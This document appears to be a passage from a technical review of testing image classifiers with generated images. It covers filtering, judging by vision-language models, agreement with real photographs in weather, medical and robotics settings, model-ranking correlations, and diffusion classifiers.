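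The CNS-Bench filter combines four scores. Two measure how well the image matches a caption, one naming only the class and the other naming the class and the change. The other two compare the altered image with its unaltered version,

similarity = cos(F₀, Fₖ),

where F₀ and Fₖ are the vectors for the image at strength 0 and strength k. One uses CLIP's vectors and the other uses DINOv2's. Each score that falls below its threshold is a vote against the image, and two votes are enough to discard it.

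Dünkel and colleagues compared this filter with CLIP similarity alone on about 18,000 labelled images. To save work, they automatically accepted images that classifiers recognised and that matched their class names well, which left about 2,700 for people to label. Judging by the reported error rates, roughly 4% of the images in the comparison were out of class. The lower rows of the table show the results of applying these error rates to a pool of 10,000 images, 400 of them out of class.

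| | CLIP similarity | Four votes |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-class images removed | 90% | 88% |
| Valid images removed | 36% | 12% |
| Out-of-class images left, of 400 | 40 | 48 |
| Valid images left, of 9,600 | 6,144 | 8,448 |
| Out-of-class share afterwards | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The two filters leave equally clean sets, but CLIP similarity discards three times as many valid images. The comparison covers only snow and cartoon style, and the team seems to have chosen the thresholds using the same labelled images. The error rates could therefore be higher for the other 12 changes.

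### How a filter can hide failures

Filtering by CLIP similarity removes many of the valid images that the test needs, because heavy snow that makes a hen hard for ResNet-50 to recognise also tends to lower the picture's CLIP similarity. Losing valid images at random would do little harm.

Suppose a classifier gets 90% of the base images right and 700 of 1,000 valid snowy images. The true drop is 20 points. If the filter discards 200 of the 300 misclassified snowy images and 160 of the 700 correctly classified ones, accuracy on the rest is 540 / 640, or 84%, and the measured drop is only 6 points. Dünkel and colleagues saw the same effect with ResNet-50. Its accuracy drop was smaller on the images that passed CLIP filtering than on the images that people had accepted, while the four-vote filter gave a drop close to the human result.

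The bias is worse when the filter is related to the model being tested. If CLIP removes every picture it can't match to the word "hen", a CLIP classifier will do well on what remains. Dünkel and colleagues kept models trained on ImageNet's labels out of their filter for this reason. But three of the filter's four votes use CLIP and the fourth uses DINOv2, and the benchmark tests models from both families. These models' small drops could therefore be partly due to the filter. Filtering the same pool with an unrelated model and comparing the rankings would help show how much.

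### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can answer specific questions about an image, so it could replace a similarity threshold. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) tested this on images that five generators made from deliberately difficult prompts. A language model turned each prompt into a question, such as how many dogs are in the picture, and compared the vision-language model's answer with the prompt. Its verdicts agreed with people's 67.4% of the time. VQAScore, which measures how likely a model is to confirm that an image matches its prompt, agreed 57.7% of the time.

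Models were more likely to call an image accurate when they had seen the prompt. An open question such as "What is the main object?" is therefore safer than "Is this a bench?" People may have the same tendency, which could have affected the ImageNet-D answers because the questions named the expected object.

Judges also need to check the attribute. If the prompt asks for a marble boat and the generator draws an ordinary wooden one, the label "boat" is still right, but the image doesn't test whether a model recognises a marble boat. On prompts for unusual textures like this, people judged that even the best of the five generators succeeded only 63% of the time.

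Guo used two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to look for wrong labels in ImageNet photographs. Each model received the picture, its label and up to four alternative labels suggested by classifiers, with dictionary definitions for all the labels. Guo counted an image as mislabelled only if both models rejected its label.

| Photographs | Wrong labels found | Correct labels rejected |
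|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 47% | 3% |
| Selected because many models or crops failed | 68% | 11% |

The judges rejected few correct labels but missed many wrong ones. On ImageNet-A, they found only one of the 14 wrong labels that a human annotator had identified. Many of ImageNet's classes are hard to tell apart, so a missing object, such as a bench, should be easier to notice than a mushroom labelled as the wrong kind. Discarding an image when either judge rejects its label would catch more wrong labels but would also discard more valid images.

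Using a stronger model as the judge does not remove the circularity. If GPT-6.1 Sol checks the images for a test of another GPT model, it may reject correct images that both models misread, which would keep those images out of the test. To find out whether this is happening, people would need to check a random sample of the rejected images as well as the accepted ones.

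## Whether failures on generated images recur on photographs

Even when a generated image has the right label, a model may get it wrong because of something peculiar to the generator. The best way to find out is to photograph the same kinds of object with and without the same change, test the same model on everything, and compare two drops:

- drop on generated images = G₀ − G₁
- drop on photographs = R₀ − R₁

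G is accuracy on generated images and R is accuracy on photographs. A 0 marks images without the change and a 1 marks images with it. If snow lowers a model's accuracy by 12 points on generated images and 11 on photographs, the generated images predicted its effect well, even if the model is more accurate on one kind of image both with and without snow.

The comparison needs many photographs. With 100 images in each of the four groups and accuracies near 80%, the difference between the two drops has a standard error of 8 points. With 1,000 in each group, it is about 2.5 points.

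Researchers rarely check whether failures on generated images recur on photographs, since a large part of the reason for generating images is to avoid photography. One design principle of *3DB* (2021), a framework that tests models on computer-rendered scenes, is that weaknesses found in simulation should hold in the physical world. But Vendrow and colleagues took only a few photographs of their plates, Metzen and colleagues had 16 photographs of orange minivans and none of ordinary ones, and the photographs in SpuriVerse were chosen because GPT-4o had already failed on them.

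### Generated weather and real weather

Dünkel and colleagues compared the generated weather images in CNS-Bench with OOD-CV, a collection of photographs of ten kinds of object in which the pose, shape, context, texture or weather is unusual. They describe it as the only photographic dataset with accurate labels for individual kinds of weather, but its test images are labelled only "weather", so they used CLIP to sort the 500 weather photographs into snow, rain, fog and unknown.

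A ResNet-50 trained on OOD-CV's 8,627 training photographs was tested on generated images of the same ten classes, with the weather at scales from 0 to 3. Accuracy on the generated images stayed near 95% up to a scale of 1.5 and began to fall at 2.0, most in fog. The table shows accuracy on the photographs, which was lower than accuracy on the generated images at every scale.

| Weather | Photographs | Accuracy (%) |
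|---|---|---|
| Snow | 273 | 70.3 |
| Rain | 74 | 66.2 |
| Fog | 24 | 62.5 |
| Unknown | 129 | 66.7 |
| All | 500 | 68.4 |

The comparison lacks R₀, the classifier's accuracy on similar photographs taken in clear weather, so it doesn't show how much of the roughly 27-point gap between 95% and 68.4% is due to real weather. The weather would account for the whole gap if R₀ were 95%, but for only about 7 points if R₀ were 75%.

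Dünkel and colleagues think that the photographs are hard for other reasons too, such as image quality, image size and noise. Some of the objects are cut off or partly hidden. The table gives this explanation some support. Where CLIP could identify the weather, the classifier was right on 69.0% of the photographs, and where CLIP could not, it was right on 66.7%. If snow and rain caused most of the mistakes, the photographs with less obvious weather should have been easier. (CLIP may also have been unsure because a picture was poor, which would make these photographs harder.)

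The generated weather may also be too mild. In the main CNS-Bench set, people could clearly identify the change in only about half of the images at a scale of 1.5, so accuracy may have stayed flat up to that scale because the images showed little weather. The add-ons that create the weather stay off for the first 15% of the denoising steps to preserve the layout, which probably makes it harder for generated snow to bury an object as real snow can.

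CLIP identified the intended weather in nearly all the generated images but classed about a quarter of the photographs as unknown. The generated weather is therefore easy to recognise, at least for CLIP, though snow can be obvious in a picture without covering the object.

Both explanations could be true, and these data cannot separate them. Fog had the lowest accuracy on photographs and the largest effect on generated images, but this apparent agreement is uncertain because the 62.5% accuracy is only 15 correct out of 24 photographs, with a standard error of about 10 points. Clear-weather photographs from the same source would supply the missing R₀. People could also rate how severe the weather looks in both sets, so the team could compare images of equal severity.

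### Do models trained on generated images do better on photographs?

Several teams have trained models on generated or edited images and then tested them on datasets built by others. If training on generated images improves performance on photographs, the two kinds of image presumably have something in common.

Zhang and colleagues tried this with ImageNet-D. They trained a ResNet-18 further on ImageNet plus either more ImageNet photographs or generated images that the surrogate models had classified correctly. The table shows accuracy in percent.

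| Extra training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.68 | 21.51 | 8.60 |
| ImageNet photographs | 59.78 | 24.78 | 10.40 |
| Easy generated images | 56.56 | 26.12 | 27.86 |

Training on the generated images added 19.26 points on ImageNet-D but only 4.61 on ObjectNet, which consists of photographs that crowdworkers took at home. Much of the larger gain may come from the model adapting to Stable Diffusion's images, since the same generator made the training and test images from the same lists of backgrounds, textures and materials.

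Generated images raised accuracy on ObjectNet by 4.61 points, only 1.34 more than the 3.27 points gained from extra photographs. But the generated images raised ordinary ImageNet accuracy by just 0.88 points, compared with 4.10 for the extra photographs, so a general improvement in recognition does not easily explain their gain on ObjectNet. Training on the relevant classes might explain it, because all the generated images show the 113 classes that ImageNet and ObjectNet share. The comparison rules this out only if the extra photographs also came from those classes.

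For CNS-Bench, Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on equal parts generated images and ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, embroidery and other renditions, rose from 27.34% to 37.57%, while its accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell from 80.15% to 78.11%. However, the team had modelled eight of the benchmark's 14 changes on ImageNet-R. Training on generated sketches and sculptures evidently helps with real ones, but the result is not evidence about snow or fog. The team also did not train a comparison model on generated images without any of the changes.

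The ImageNet-E experiment used ordinary photographs. Li and colleagues found that ResNet-50 was sensitive to backgrounds, then trained a ResNet-50 while randomly replacing the backgrounds behind objects. They had masks for only 8,781 training photographs, about 0.7% of ImageNet, yet accuracy rose on every test set. The table gives percentages.

| Test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.5 | 79.0 |
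| ImageNet-V2, newer photographs chosen in a similar way | 65.7 | 67.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 6.5 | 9.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 39.6 | 40.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 27.5 | 29.4 |
| ImageNet-E | 83.7 | 85.0 |

The error on ImageNet-C also fell, from 68.6 to 65.8.

The gain on ImageNet-E, where the weakness first appeared, is among the smallest. The 83.7% probably measures backgrounds alone, because it matches ResNet-50's average over the no-change control and the three non-adversarial background edits. Its average over all ten edits is 77.0% in the main results. The new training removed about 8% of the errors on these ImageNet-E images and about 7% of the errors on ordinary ImageNet photographs. If it had mainly fixed a weakness on unusual backgrounds, the reduction on ImageNet-E should be clearly larger than the reduction on ordinary photographs.

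Such gains are only indirect evidence that the original diagnosis was right. Replacing backgrounds makes the training data more varied, which often helps a network whatever its weaknesses are. Most sketches have almost no background, so a gain on sketches is better explained by the added variety than by reduced sensitivity to backgrounds. The diagnosis may also be right even if the chosen training doesn't fix the model's failures on unusual backgrounds.

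A stricter experiment would train one copy of the model on photographs with swapped backgrounds and another on the same photographs altered in some unrelated way. If the first copy outperformed the second mainly on photographs with unusual backgrounds, that would support the diagnosis.

### Driving in fog, snow and darkness

Outside object recognition, matched photographs are easier to find. ACDC is a set of driving photographs taken in fog, rain and snow, and at night. According to *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), the regions and scenes in ACDC are similar to those in Cityscapes, a standard collection of street photographs.

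*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (Loiseau, Vu and colleagues, 2023) checked generated images of bad weather against ACDC. It tested 40 models that label every pixel of a street scene with a class such as road, car or person, and that were trained only on Cityscapes. It scored them by mean intersection over union. For each class, this divides the area where the model's labels and the correct labels agree by the area that either covers, and the results are then averaged over the classes.

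The team generated the test images using Stable Diffusion with a ControlNet, which makes the generator follow a map of what should appear where. They trained the ControlNet on Cityscapes photographs and their label maps, without any bad-weather photographs, although Stable Diffusion's own training data must have included many. For each test image, they supplied a caption ending in "in fog" or "in snow" and a label map, which also provided the correct label for every pixel.

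They then calculated the correlation between the models' scores on generated images and on photographs, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship.

| Source of test images | Night | Rain | Snow | Fog | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The last column uses photographs of Indian roads instead of ACDC. At night, the models' scores on ordinary Cityscapes photographs correlated with their real night scores less than half as strongly as the 0.85 for generated night images, so the generated darkness added a lot of information. In fog, ordinary Cityscapes photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.5 images both had a correlation of 0.78 with real fog scores, and the larger generator's images had a higher one.

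These figures measure agreement across many models. They do not show that generated fog lowers a particular model's score as much as real fog does. If every model lost 10 points on generated fog and 30 on real fog, the correlation would still be perfect.

The agreement is also much weaker for individual classes. In fog, the correlation was 0.83 for trucks but 0.03 for walls. It was 0.32 for buses at night and −0.16 for bicycles in India. Loiseau and colleagues point out that buses and bicycles are rare in those photographs, which makes the scores unreliable. Still, these results give little support for using generated images to find out which objects a model will miss in fog.

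The labels also have a weakness, because the generated snow may cover a pavement that the map still labels as pavement. ACDC's annotators similarly used clear pictures to see what was behind the snow, but they could mark a region as ambiguous.

In another experiment, the team used generated images to recalibrate the models, adjusting each model's confidence to match how often it is right. Generated rain improved calibration on real rain for all 40 models. So did a mixture of 27 other places, seasons and kinds of weather, including cities, storms and fog, with no prompt for rain. The improvement therefore did not depend on the generator drawing rain correctly, which means that improvement from training on generated images does not by itself show that the images are accurate.

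Tests of whether failures under simple image processing recur on photographs have had mixed results. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared segmentation models' scores under the 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C with their scores in real bad conditions. Scores averaged over all the corruptions agreed strongly with the real scores, as did scores under artificial snow. Scores under artificial fog and brightness agreed only weakly, so a corruption evidently need not predict failures in the real condition it is named after.

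### X-rays from a different scanner

*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) compared the performance drops themselves. Its generator, which does not use text, compresses an X-ray into hidden variables, changes the recorded scanner type and rebuilds the image from the same variables, so the patient's anatomy stays largely the same.

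The team trained classifiers to detect pneumonia in X-rays from one manufacturer's scanners, then tested the classifiers on X-rays converted to imitate a second manufacturer's scanners and on real X-rays from those scanners. The real X-rays matched the original test group in their mix of ages and pneumonia cases. Otherwise, older or sicker patients could have changed the score even with the same scanner.

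The classifiers sorted mammograms into four categories of breast density. The table shows the average gap between the predicted and real changes in score, so lower is better. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a gap of 0.01 is one point out of 100. The last column gives the range for five simple alterations, such as more contrast or blur.

| New scanner | Converted images | Simple alterations |
|---|---|---|
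| X-ray, Philips | 0.017 | 0.041–0.045 |
| X-ray, IDC | 0.032 | 0.031–0.086 |
| Mammogram, Senograph 2000D | 0.031 | 0.033–0.040 |
| Mammogram, Lorad Selenia | 0.007 | 0.004–0.006 |
| Mammogram, Clearview CSm | 0.003 | 0.013–0.019 |

The converted images correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for every X-ray classifier, including a rise on IDC scanners, and for 96% of the combinations of mammogram classifier and scanner. They predicted the size of the change less reliably. For the Senograph 2000D, they underestimated the drop and were barely more accurate than the simple alterations.

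For the X-ray scanners, the predicted and real changes had a correlation of 0.93. This overstates how closely they matched, because the score fell on one scanner and rose on the other, and predicting both directions correctly is enough to produce a high correlation. Kendall's τ, which measures how often two rankings put a pair of results in the same order, was only 0.49.

Changing the patient's recorded sex had smaller effects, and the converted images predicted the direction of these effects in 83% of cases. The team acknowledges that the conversion may also change anything else that differs between men's and women's X-rays in the collection.

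The generator had been trained on images from the new scanners, but not on images of the test patients or on any diagnoses. The method therefore suits a hospital that has images from a new scanner but no diagnoses for them. The experiment does not show whether a generator could predict failures on a scanner missing from its training data.

### Staging the failures that edited images predict

The most direct test comes from robotics. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) edited a robot's camera images to predict the conditions in which it would fail, then set up the same conditions in the laboratory.

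The robot arm had learned to pick up objects from more than 3,000 demonstrations, all on a pink table under the same lighting. The team tested two control networks, which each succeeded about 65% of the time in those conditions. One also used conventional planning for part of the movement. The 12 changes were red, green or blue lighting, a red, green or blue table surface, four distracting objects, a person standing close by, and a different table height.

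The prediction has four steps:

1. The image editor Imagen 3 makes four edited versions of a camera image from a written instruction, such as adding a black trash can at the edge of the mat.
2. A vision-language model picks the best version, or rejects all four if none shows the change properly.
3. Software compares the control network's internal vector for the edited image with its vectors for the most similar training images. If the distance exceeds a threshold, it flags the image as unfamiliar.
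4. The predicted success rate is 1 minus the share of flagged images. The team sets the threshold so that this gives the right answer, about 65%, for ordinary images.

The team used 100 edited images for each change and ran at least 20 real trials for each change and network, more than 500 in all. They staged both the changes that looked harmless and those that looked dangerous, so the trials could reveal false alarms and missed failures.

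Tests on the edited images correctly predicted that changing the table height would lower the success rate far more than having a person stand nearby. With the planning network, raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut the real success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference. Across all 12 changes, the rank correlation between predicted and real success was 0.8 for this network and 0.7 for the other, and the predictions were off by an average of 10 and 19 percentage points respectively.

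Majumdar and colleagues regard errors of this size as roughly what chance would produce with 20 trials. Even perfect predictions would differ from the results of 20 trials by up to about 9 points on average, so chance could explain roughly all of the 10-point error but only part of the second network's 19-point error. The team also used different settings for the two networks when comparing images. If they chose these settings after seeing the trials, the predictions would be less accurate for a new robot.

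The team also repeated the last two steps with real camera images from the trials instead of the edited ones. The average errors were 20 and 21 points, no better than with the edited images, although there were only about 20 real images per change instead of 100. Much of the error may come from using unfamiliarity to predict failure, rather than from the edits.

The edits have visible faults. Changing the colour of the light leaves the shadows as they were, and an object added to the overhead view may have a different shape in the view from the robot's wrist. The edited images also show only the start of each attempt. Other researchers generate video of the whole task. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey of that work, reports that predicted success rates do not always match real ones but still help to rank control systems.

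Majumdar and colleagues also collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where they had predicted the worst performance: blue light, a blue table and a different table height. Further training on these made the robot two to seven times as successful in those conditions, but also two to five times as successful under the other colours of light and table, which the new demonstrations did not cover. As with the swapped backgrounds in ImageNet photographs, the benefit spread well beyond the predicted weaknesses, so the real trials before retraining are much better evidence for the predictions than the improvement afterwards.

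## Whether generated and real test sets rank models alike

Someone choosing between several models mainly needs to know which is best, not exactly how often each will fail. A generated test set could help identify the best model even if the accuracy drops it produces are larger or smaller than those on real images.

Two test sets can easily rank models in the same order, because a model that is more accurate on one set of images tends to be more accurate on others. A generated test set is useful for choosing a model only if it predicts the ranking on real photographs better than ordinary ImageNet accuracy does.

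### The accuracy line

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and plotted their accuracy on several new sets of photographs against their accuracy on ImageNet. The models with standard training fell close to a single straight line once both axes were rescaled with the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out accuracies near 0% and 100%. The line explained almost all of the variation between models on ImageNet-V2, 95% on ObjectNet, and 95% and 83% on two sets of video frames. Dünkel and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Miller and colleagues, *Accuracy on the Line*, for the same linear relationship.

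Effective robustness is a model's distance above or below the line:

effective robustness = a₂ − β(a₁),

where a₁ is the model's accuracy on ImageNet, a₂ is its accuracy on the new set and β(a₁) is the accuracy that the line predicts. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. Suppose the line predicts 70% for the first and 82% for the second. The first model is then 5 points above the line and the second 6 points below it, although the second is still slightly more accurate on the new photographs.

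If a plot of accuracy on the new set against accuracy on ImageNet puts every model exactly on a rising line, both sets rank the models in the same order. The new set still shows how far accuracy drops, but it gives no new reason to prefer one model to another. The order can change only if some models are off the line.

In 2020, few accurate models were far from the line, and most of those above it had been trained on much more data. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line, and several models trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above. More data was not always enough, since a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below.

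A model above the line is not necessarily better either. Models trained to resist tiny pixel changes were on average 6.7 points above the line in a test of consistency across neighbouring video frames. But the ResNet-50s among them were 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the same network without this training. They were above the line only because their ordinary accuracy had fallen even further.

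Taori and colleagues also found that robustness to artificial changes, such as blur, noise and style transfer, at most weakly predicted robustness on new photographs. They did not test images from text-to-image models.

Dünkel and colleagues used 16 models trained on ImageNet's labels to test for a linear relationship between accuracy on ImageNet photographs and accuracy on CNS-Bench's generated images. The relationship was significant for most types and strengths of change, though it was weaker for some than for others. ConvNeXt had a worse relative corruption error than DeiT3, but it did better than DeiT3 when the team took each model's accuracy on the generated images and subtracted the accuracy that the linear fit predicted.

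### Average drops and slopes in ImageNet\*

Two attribute changes can lower average accuracy by the same amount and still affect strong and weak models differently. For each of the 23 changes in ImageNet\*, Vendrow and colleagues therefore calculated both the average accuracy drop from the generated base images and the slope of the line through all the models when accuracy on the changed images is plotted against accuracy on the base images.

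With a slope of 1, a model that gains 10 points on the base images also gains 10 on the changed images, so its drop stays the same. With a slope of 0.5, it gains only 5 on the changed images, so its drop grows by 5 points. A better model can therefore have a larger drop without being worse at handling the change.

Putting objects "in the water" and showing them in "studio lighting" caused similar average drops in accuracy, but the slope was higher for water. Better ImageNet models were therefore noticeably better at recognising objects in water but only slightly better at recognising them in studio lighting. Changes of lighting generally had lower slopes than changes of background, with changes of colour in between. Pencil sketches and embroidery were far from all the other changes in both average drop and slope.

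These results suggest that improving general ImageNet accuracy will help more with unusual backgrounds than with unusual lighting. However, wrong labels can also flatten a slope. If a share π of the changed images does not show the object and every model gets those wrong, measured accuracy is (1 − π) times the accuracy on valid images, and the slope shrinks by the same factor. If 10% of the images are invalid, a true slope of 1 would appear as 0.9. The filter kept 66.6% of the studio-lighting images and 60.1% of the water images, but these rates do not measure how many wrong labels remained in each set.

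Both axes also show accuracy on generated images. The slopes relate models' accuracy on plain generated objects to their accuracy under generated lighting, and Vendrow and colleagues did not measure the same slopes on photographs.

### Comparing ImageNet-D with ObjectNet

Zhang and colleagues tested the same models on ImageNet-D and on the photographs in ObjectNet. They do not report how well the two rankings agree, but this can be calculated from their published accuracies. The table ranks the seven ordinary classifiers and three CLIP models in their main results, with 1 as the best. It leaves out the vision-language models, which were tested with only two candidate names per image.

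| Model | ObjectNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet-D accuracy (%) | ObjectNet rank | ImageNet-D rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 54.87 | 21.90 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 43.67 | 21.61 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 42.89 | 21.96 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 34.79 | 12.00 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 34.37 | 10.98 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| ViT-L/16 | 32.70 | 9.27 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
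| ResNet-101 | 32.34 | 12.64 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| DenseNet-161 | 31.86 | 11.85 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| ViT-B/32 | 27.59 | 8.07 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| VGG19 | 27.19 | 10.28 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation is

1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The squared differences add up to 38, so the correlation for all ten models is 1 − 228/990 = **0.77**. For the seven ordinary classifiers alone, they add up to 32, and the correlation is 1 − 192/336 = **0.43**. If the two rankings were unrelated, seven models would produce a value at least that high nearly one time in five.

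The correlation is higher for all ten models because every CLIP model ranks above every ordinary classifier on both test sets. If the order within each group were random, the squared rank differences would add up to 56 on average for the seven classifiers and 4 for the three CLIP models, and the expected correlation would still be 1 − 360/990 = 0.64. Most of the 0.77 therefore reflects the gap between the two families of models.

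The correlation also depends on which models are included. Adding the ten additional ordinary classifiers from Zhang and colleagues' supplement raises it. The next table also shows how well plain ImageNet accuracy predicts the models' ranking on ObjectNet.

| Models compared | ImageNet-D and ObjectNet | ImageNet and ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| 7 ordinary classifiers | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| The same 7 and 3 CLIP models | 0.77 | 0.19 |
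| 17 ordinary classifiers | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| The same 17 and 3 CLIP models | 0.81 | 0.74 |

For ordinary classifiers, ImageNet accuracy predicts the ObjectNet order almost perfectly, as expected from the accuracy line. ImageNet-D accuracy predicts it less well. For example, Wide ResNet-50 ranks 4th of the 17 models on ImageNet and 5th on ObjectNet, but 13th on ImageNet-D. These differences in rank may come partly from how the surrogate models selected the images. Many of the scores are also too close together to rank the models reliably.

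ObjectNet is an imperfect basis for comparison because its photographs do not deliberately vary in texture or material. That does not seem to explain the low agreement, because ObjectNet does vary backgrounds, and its correlation with ImageNet-D's changed-background images is still only 0.25 for the seven classifiers. Across the 17 classifiers, ImageNet-9, which uses simple cut-and-paste backgrounds, correlates at 0.75 with ObjectNet, slightly higher than ImageNet-D's 0.70.

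ImageNet-D helps in ranking the three CLIP models, which have a large lead on ObjectNet but rank only 4th, 8th and 10th of the ten models on ImageNet. ImageNet-D shows their lead, even though three of its four surrogates were CLIP models. In CNS-Bench, CLIP ViT-B/16 is 9 points less accurate than an ordinary ViT-B/16 on ImageNet photographs but 12 points more accurate on the most strongly changed images.

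This evidence still covers only one family of models, which may have had a shorter list of answers on ImageNet-D and helped to filter CNS-Bench.

More training data can improve results on ImageNet-D, as it can on the photographic tests. ConvNeXt did better on ImageNet-D's backgrounds, textures and materials when it was first trained on a larger version of ImageNet. This gain may be no larger than the improvement in ConvNeXt's ordinary accuracy would predict, and checking that would require comparing the two.

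### Agreement between Dysca and other benchmarks

*Dysca* compares its rankings of vision-language models with those from three benchmarks that do not use generated images: MMBench, SeedBench-2 and OCRBench (which tests reading text in pictures). Each comparison includes only the models, tasks and question types that the two benchmarks share. The table shows Spearman's correlation, with Kendall's τ in brackets.

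| Images from Dysca | MMBench | OCRBench | SeedBench-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All styles | 0.70 (0.60) | 0.90 (0.80) | 0.46 (0.43) |
| Realistic styles only | 0.70 (0.60) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.64 (0.62) |

The team concludes that generated images are valid for evaluating these models. The model rankings agreed more closely with those from SeedBench-2, which contains only realistic images, when the comparison excluded paintings and other non-realistic styles, as one would expect if style affects the rankings.

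But the comparisons probably involve very few models. Dysca tested 26 models but does not state how many each comparison includes. The correlations for MMBench and OCRBench are consistent with five models, and those for SeedBench-2 with seven. With five models, unrelated rankings would produce a correlation of 0.70 or more about 12% of the time, and the rise from 0.90 to 1.00 on OCRBench would mean only that two neighbouring models had swapped places.

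Removing the questions that the six best models got wrong could also have hidden differences among the strongest models. The comparison has no baseline such as ImageNet accuracy, so it is unclear whether Dysca scores predict model rankings on MMBench better than another benchmark would.

The team also measured how similar the benchmarks' images are. It encoded up to 3,000 images from each of nine benchmarks with CLIP and calculated the distance between the resulting sets of vectors. Dysca's average distance from the others was 0.22, in the middle of a range from 0.15 to 0.35. Its images are therefore not unusually different from those in other benchmarks, at least as CLIP encodes them, but models may still make different mistakes on them.

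### Are diffusion classifiers more or less robust?

Generated and real test sets seem to disagree about one unusual kind of model. A diffusion model that learned to draw particular classes can also classify images. The software adds noise to a photograph, asks the model to predict the noise once for each class, and chooses the class with the smallest error:

predicted class = argmin over y of the average of ‖ε_θ(xₜ, y) − ε‖².

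Here ε_θ(xₜ, y) is the model's noise estimate for class y, and the average is over several random draws of the noise ε. Such a model is called a generative classifier because it learns what images of each class look like, whereas an ordinary, or discriminative, classifier only learns to tell the classes apart.

Dünkel and colleagues tested an ImageNet-trained diffusion classifier on about 12,000 of their generated images, which covered only snow and cartoon style. Its accuracy fell by 10.6 points on average, compared with 7 for an ordinary vision transformer and 5 for the self-supervised MAE. The gap widened as the changes became stronger. Testing the diffusion classifier took about 4,000 GPU hours, four times as long as testing all the other models.

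Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion on existing benchmarks. The table shows percent accuracy on their four image datasets, measured on images from the new hospital for Camelyon and on the worst group for the others.

| Test set | What can mislead the classifier | Ordinary training | Best of three special methods | Diffusion classifier |
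|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land or water behind a bird | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | Gender, when judging whether hair is blond | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon | How a hospital prepares tissue slides | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | Region and date of a satellite image | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |

Higher accuracy does not always mean greater effective robustness. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the diffusion classifiers were also more accurate on ordinary test images, and they fell on the same line as the other models. They were above the line on CelebA and possibly on Camelyon, where the results were noisy. A similar classifier for text was above the line on a set of online comments.

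The two studies test different kinds of change, which may explain much of the conflict. In Waterbirds and CelebA, a misleading clue is common in the training data, and the test measures accuracy on images where that clue points to the wrong answer. Li and colleagues argue that an ordinary classifier can get most training images right from the background and then has little left to learn from them, while a generative classifier has to model the bird as well. In their text experiment, the training signal from the most common examples quickly faded for the ordinary classifier but not for the generative one.

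Snow and cartoon style change how the object itself looks, without necessarily adding a misleading clue. If a model scores an image by how well it can predict every part of it, its performance may drop more when most of those parts look unfamiliar. This is plausible, but neither team tested it.

Li and colleagues' simplified experiment also shows that generative classifiers do not always outperform discriminative ones. They made artificial data with one reliable feature, one misleading feature that matched the label 90% of the time, and 1,024 noise features. The reliable feature was the label (−1 or +1) plus random variation with a standard deviation of 0.15. A simple generative method gave almost no weight to the misleading feature after 16 examples, while a discriminative one relied on that feature until it had seen thousands. But when the standard deviation rose to 0.6, the generative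 method did worse than the discriminative one on both ordinary and misleading examples.

Training also differed, as Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch on each dataset, which keeps the comparison fair but makes the ordinary classifiers weak. On the worst group in Waterbirds, their ordinary training reached 32.2%, whereas Roder and Schweighofer reported 74.9% for ordinary training and 90.7% for DFR. Pre-training probably explains much of that difference. Model size is a less likely explanation, because larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds. The diffusion classifier's 79.4% is a large improvement over networks trained from scratch, but not the best known result.

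In CNS-Bench, by contrast, the competing transformers were trained on all of ImageNet, probably with heavy data augmentation. Li and colleagues note that it is unclear how to use some kinds of augmentation, such as blending two training images, with generative classifiers. The two studies also use different measures. Dünkel and colleagues report average drops, which do not account for the accuracy line.

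Li and colleagues cite an earlier result on photographs that is closer to the CNS-Bench experiment. A diffusion classifier trained only on ImageNet scored above the accuracy line on ImageNet-A. But ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so a classifier that makes different mistakes could score well on it without being more robust in general.

Researchers could settle the disagreement by testing the same ImageNet-trained diffusion classifier and transformers on real photographs of snow and on drawings made by people. They could also train both kinds of model on generated images with a planted link between class and background, as in Spawrious. If the diffusion classifier did better than the transformers in the planted-link test but worse on the real snow photographs and drawings, the type of change in the images would explain the conflict better than the use of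 generated images.
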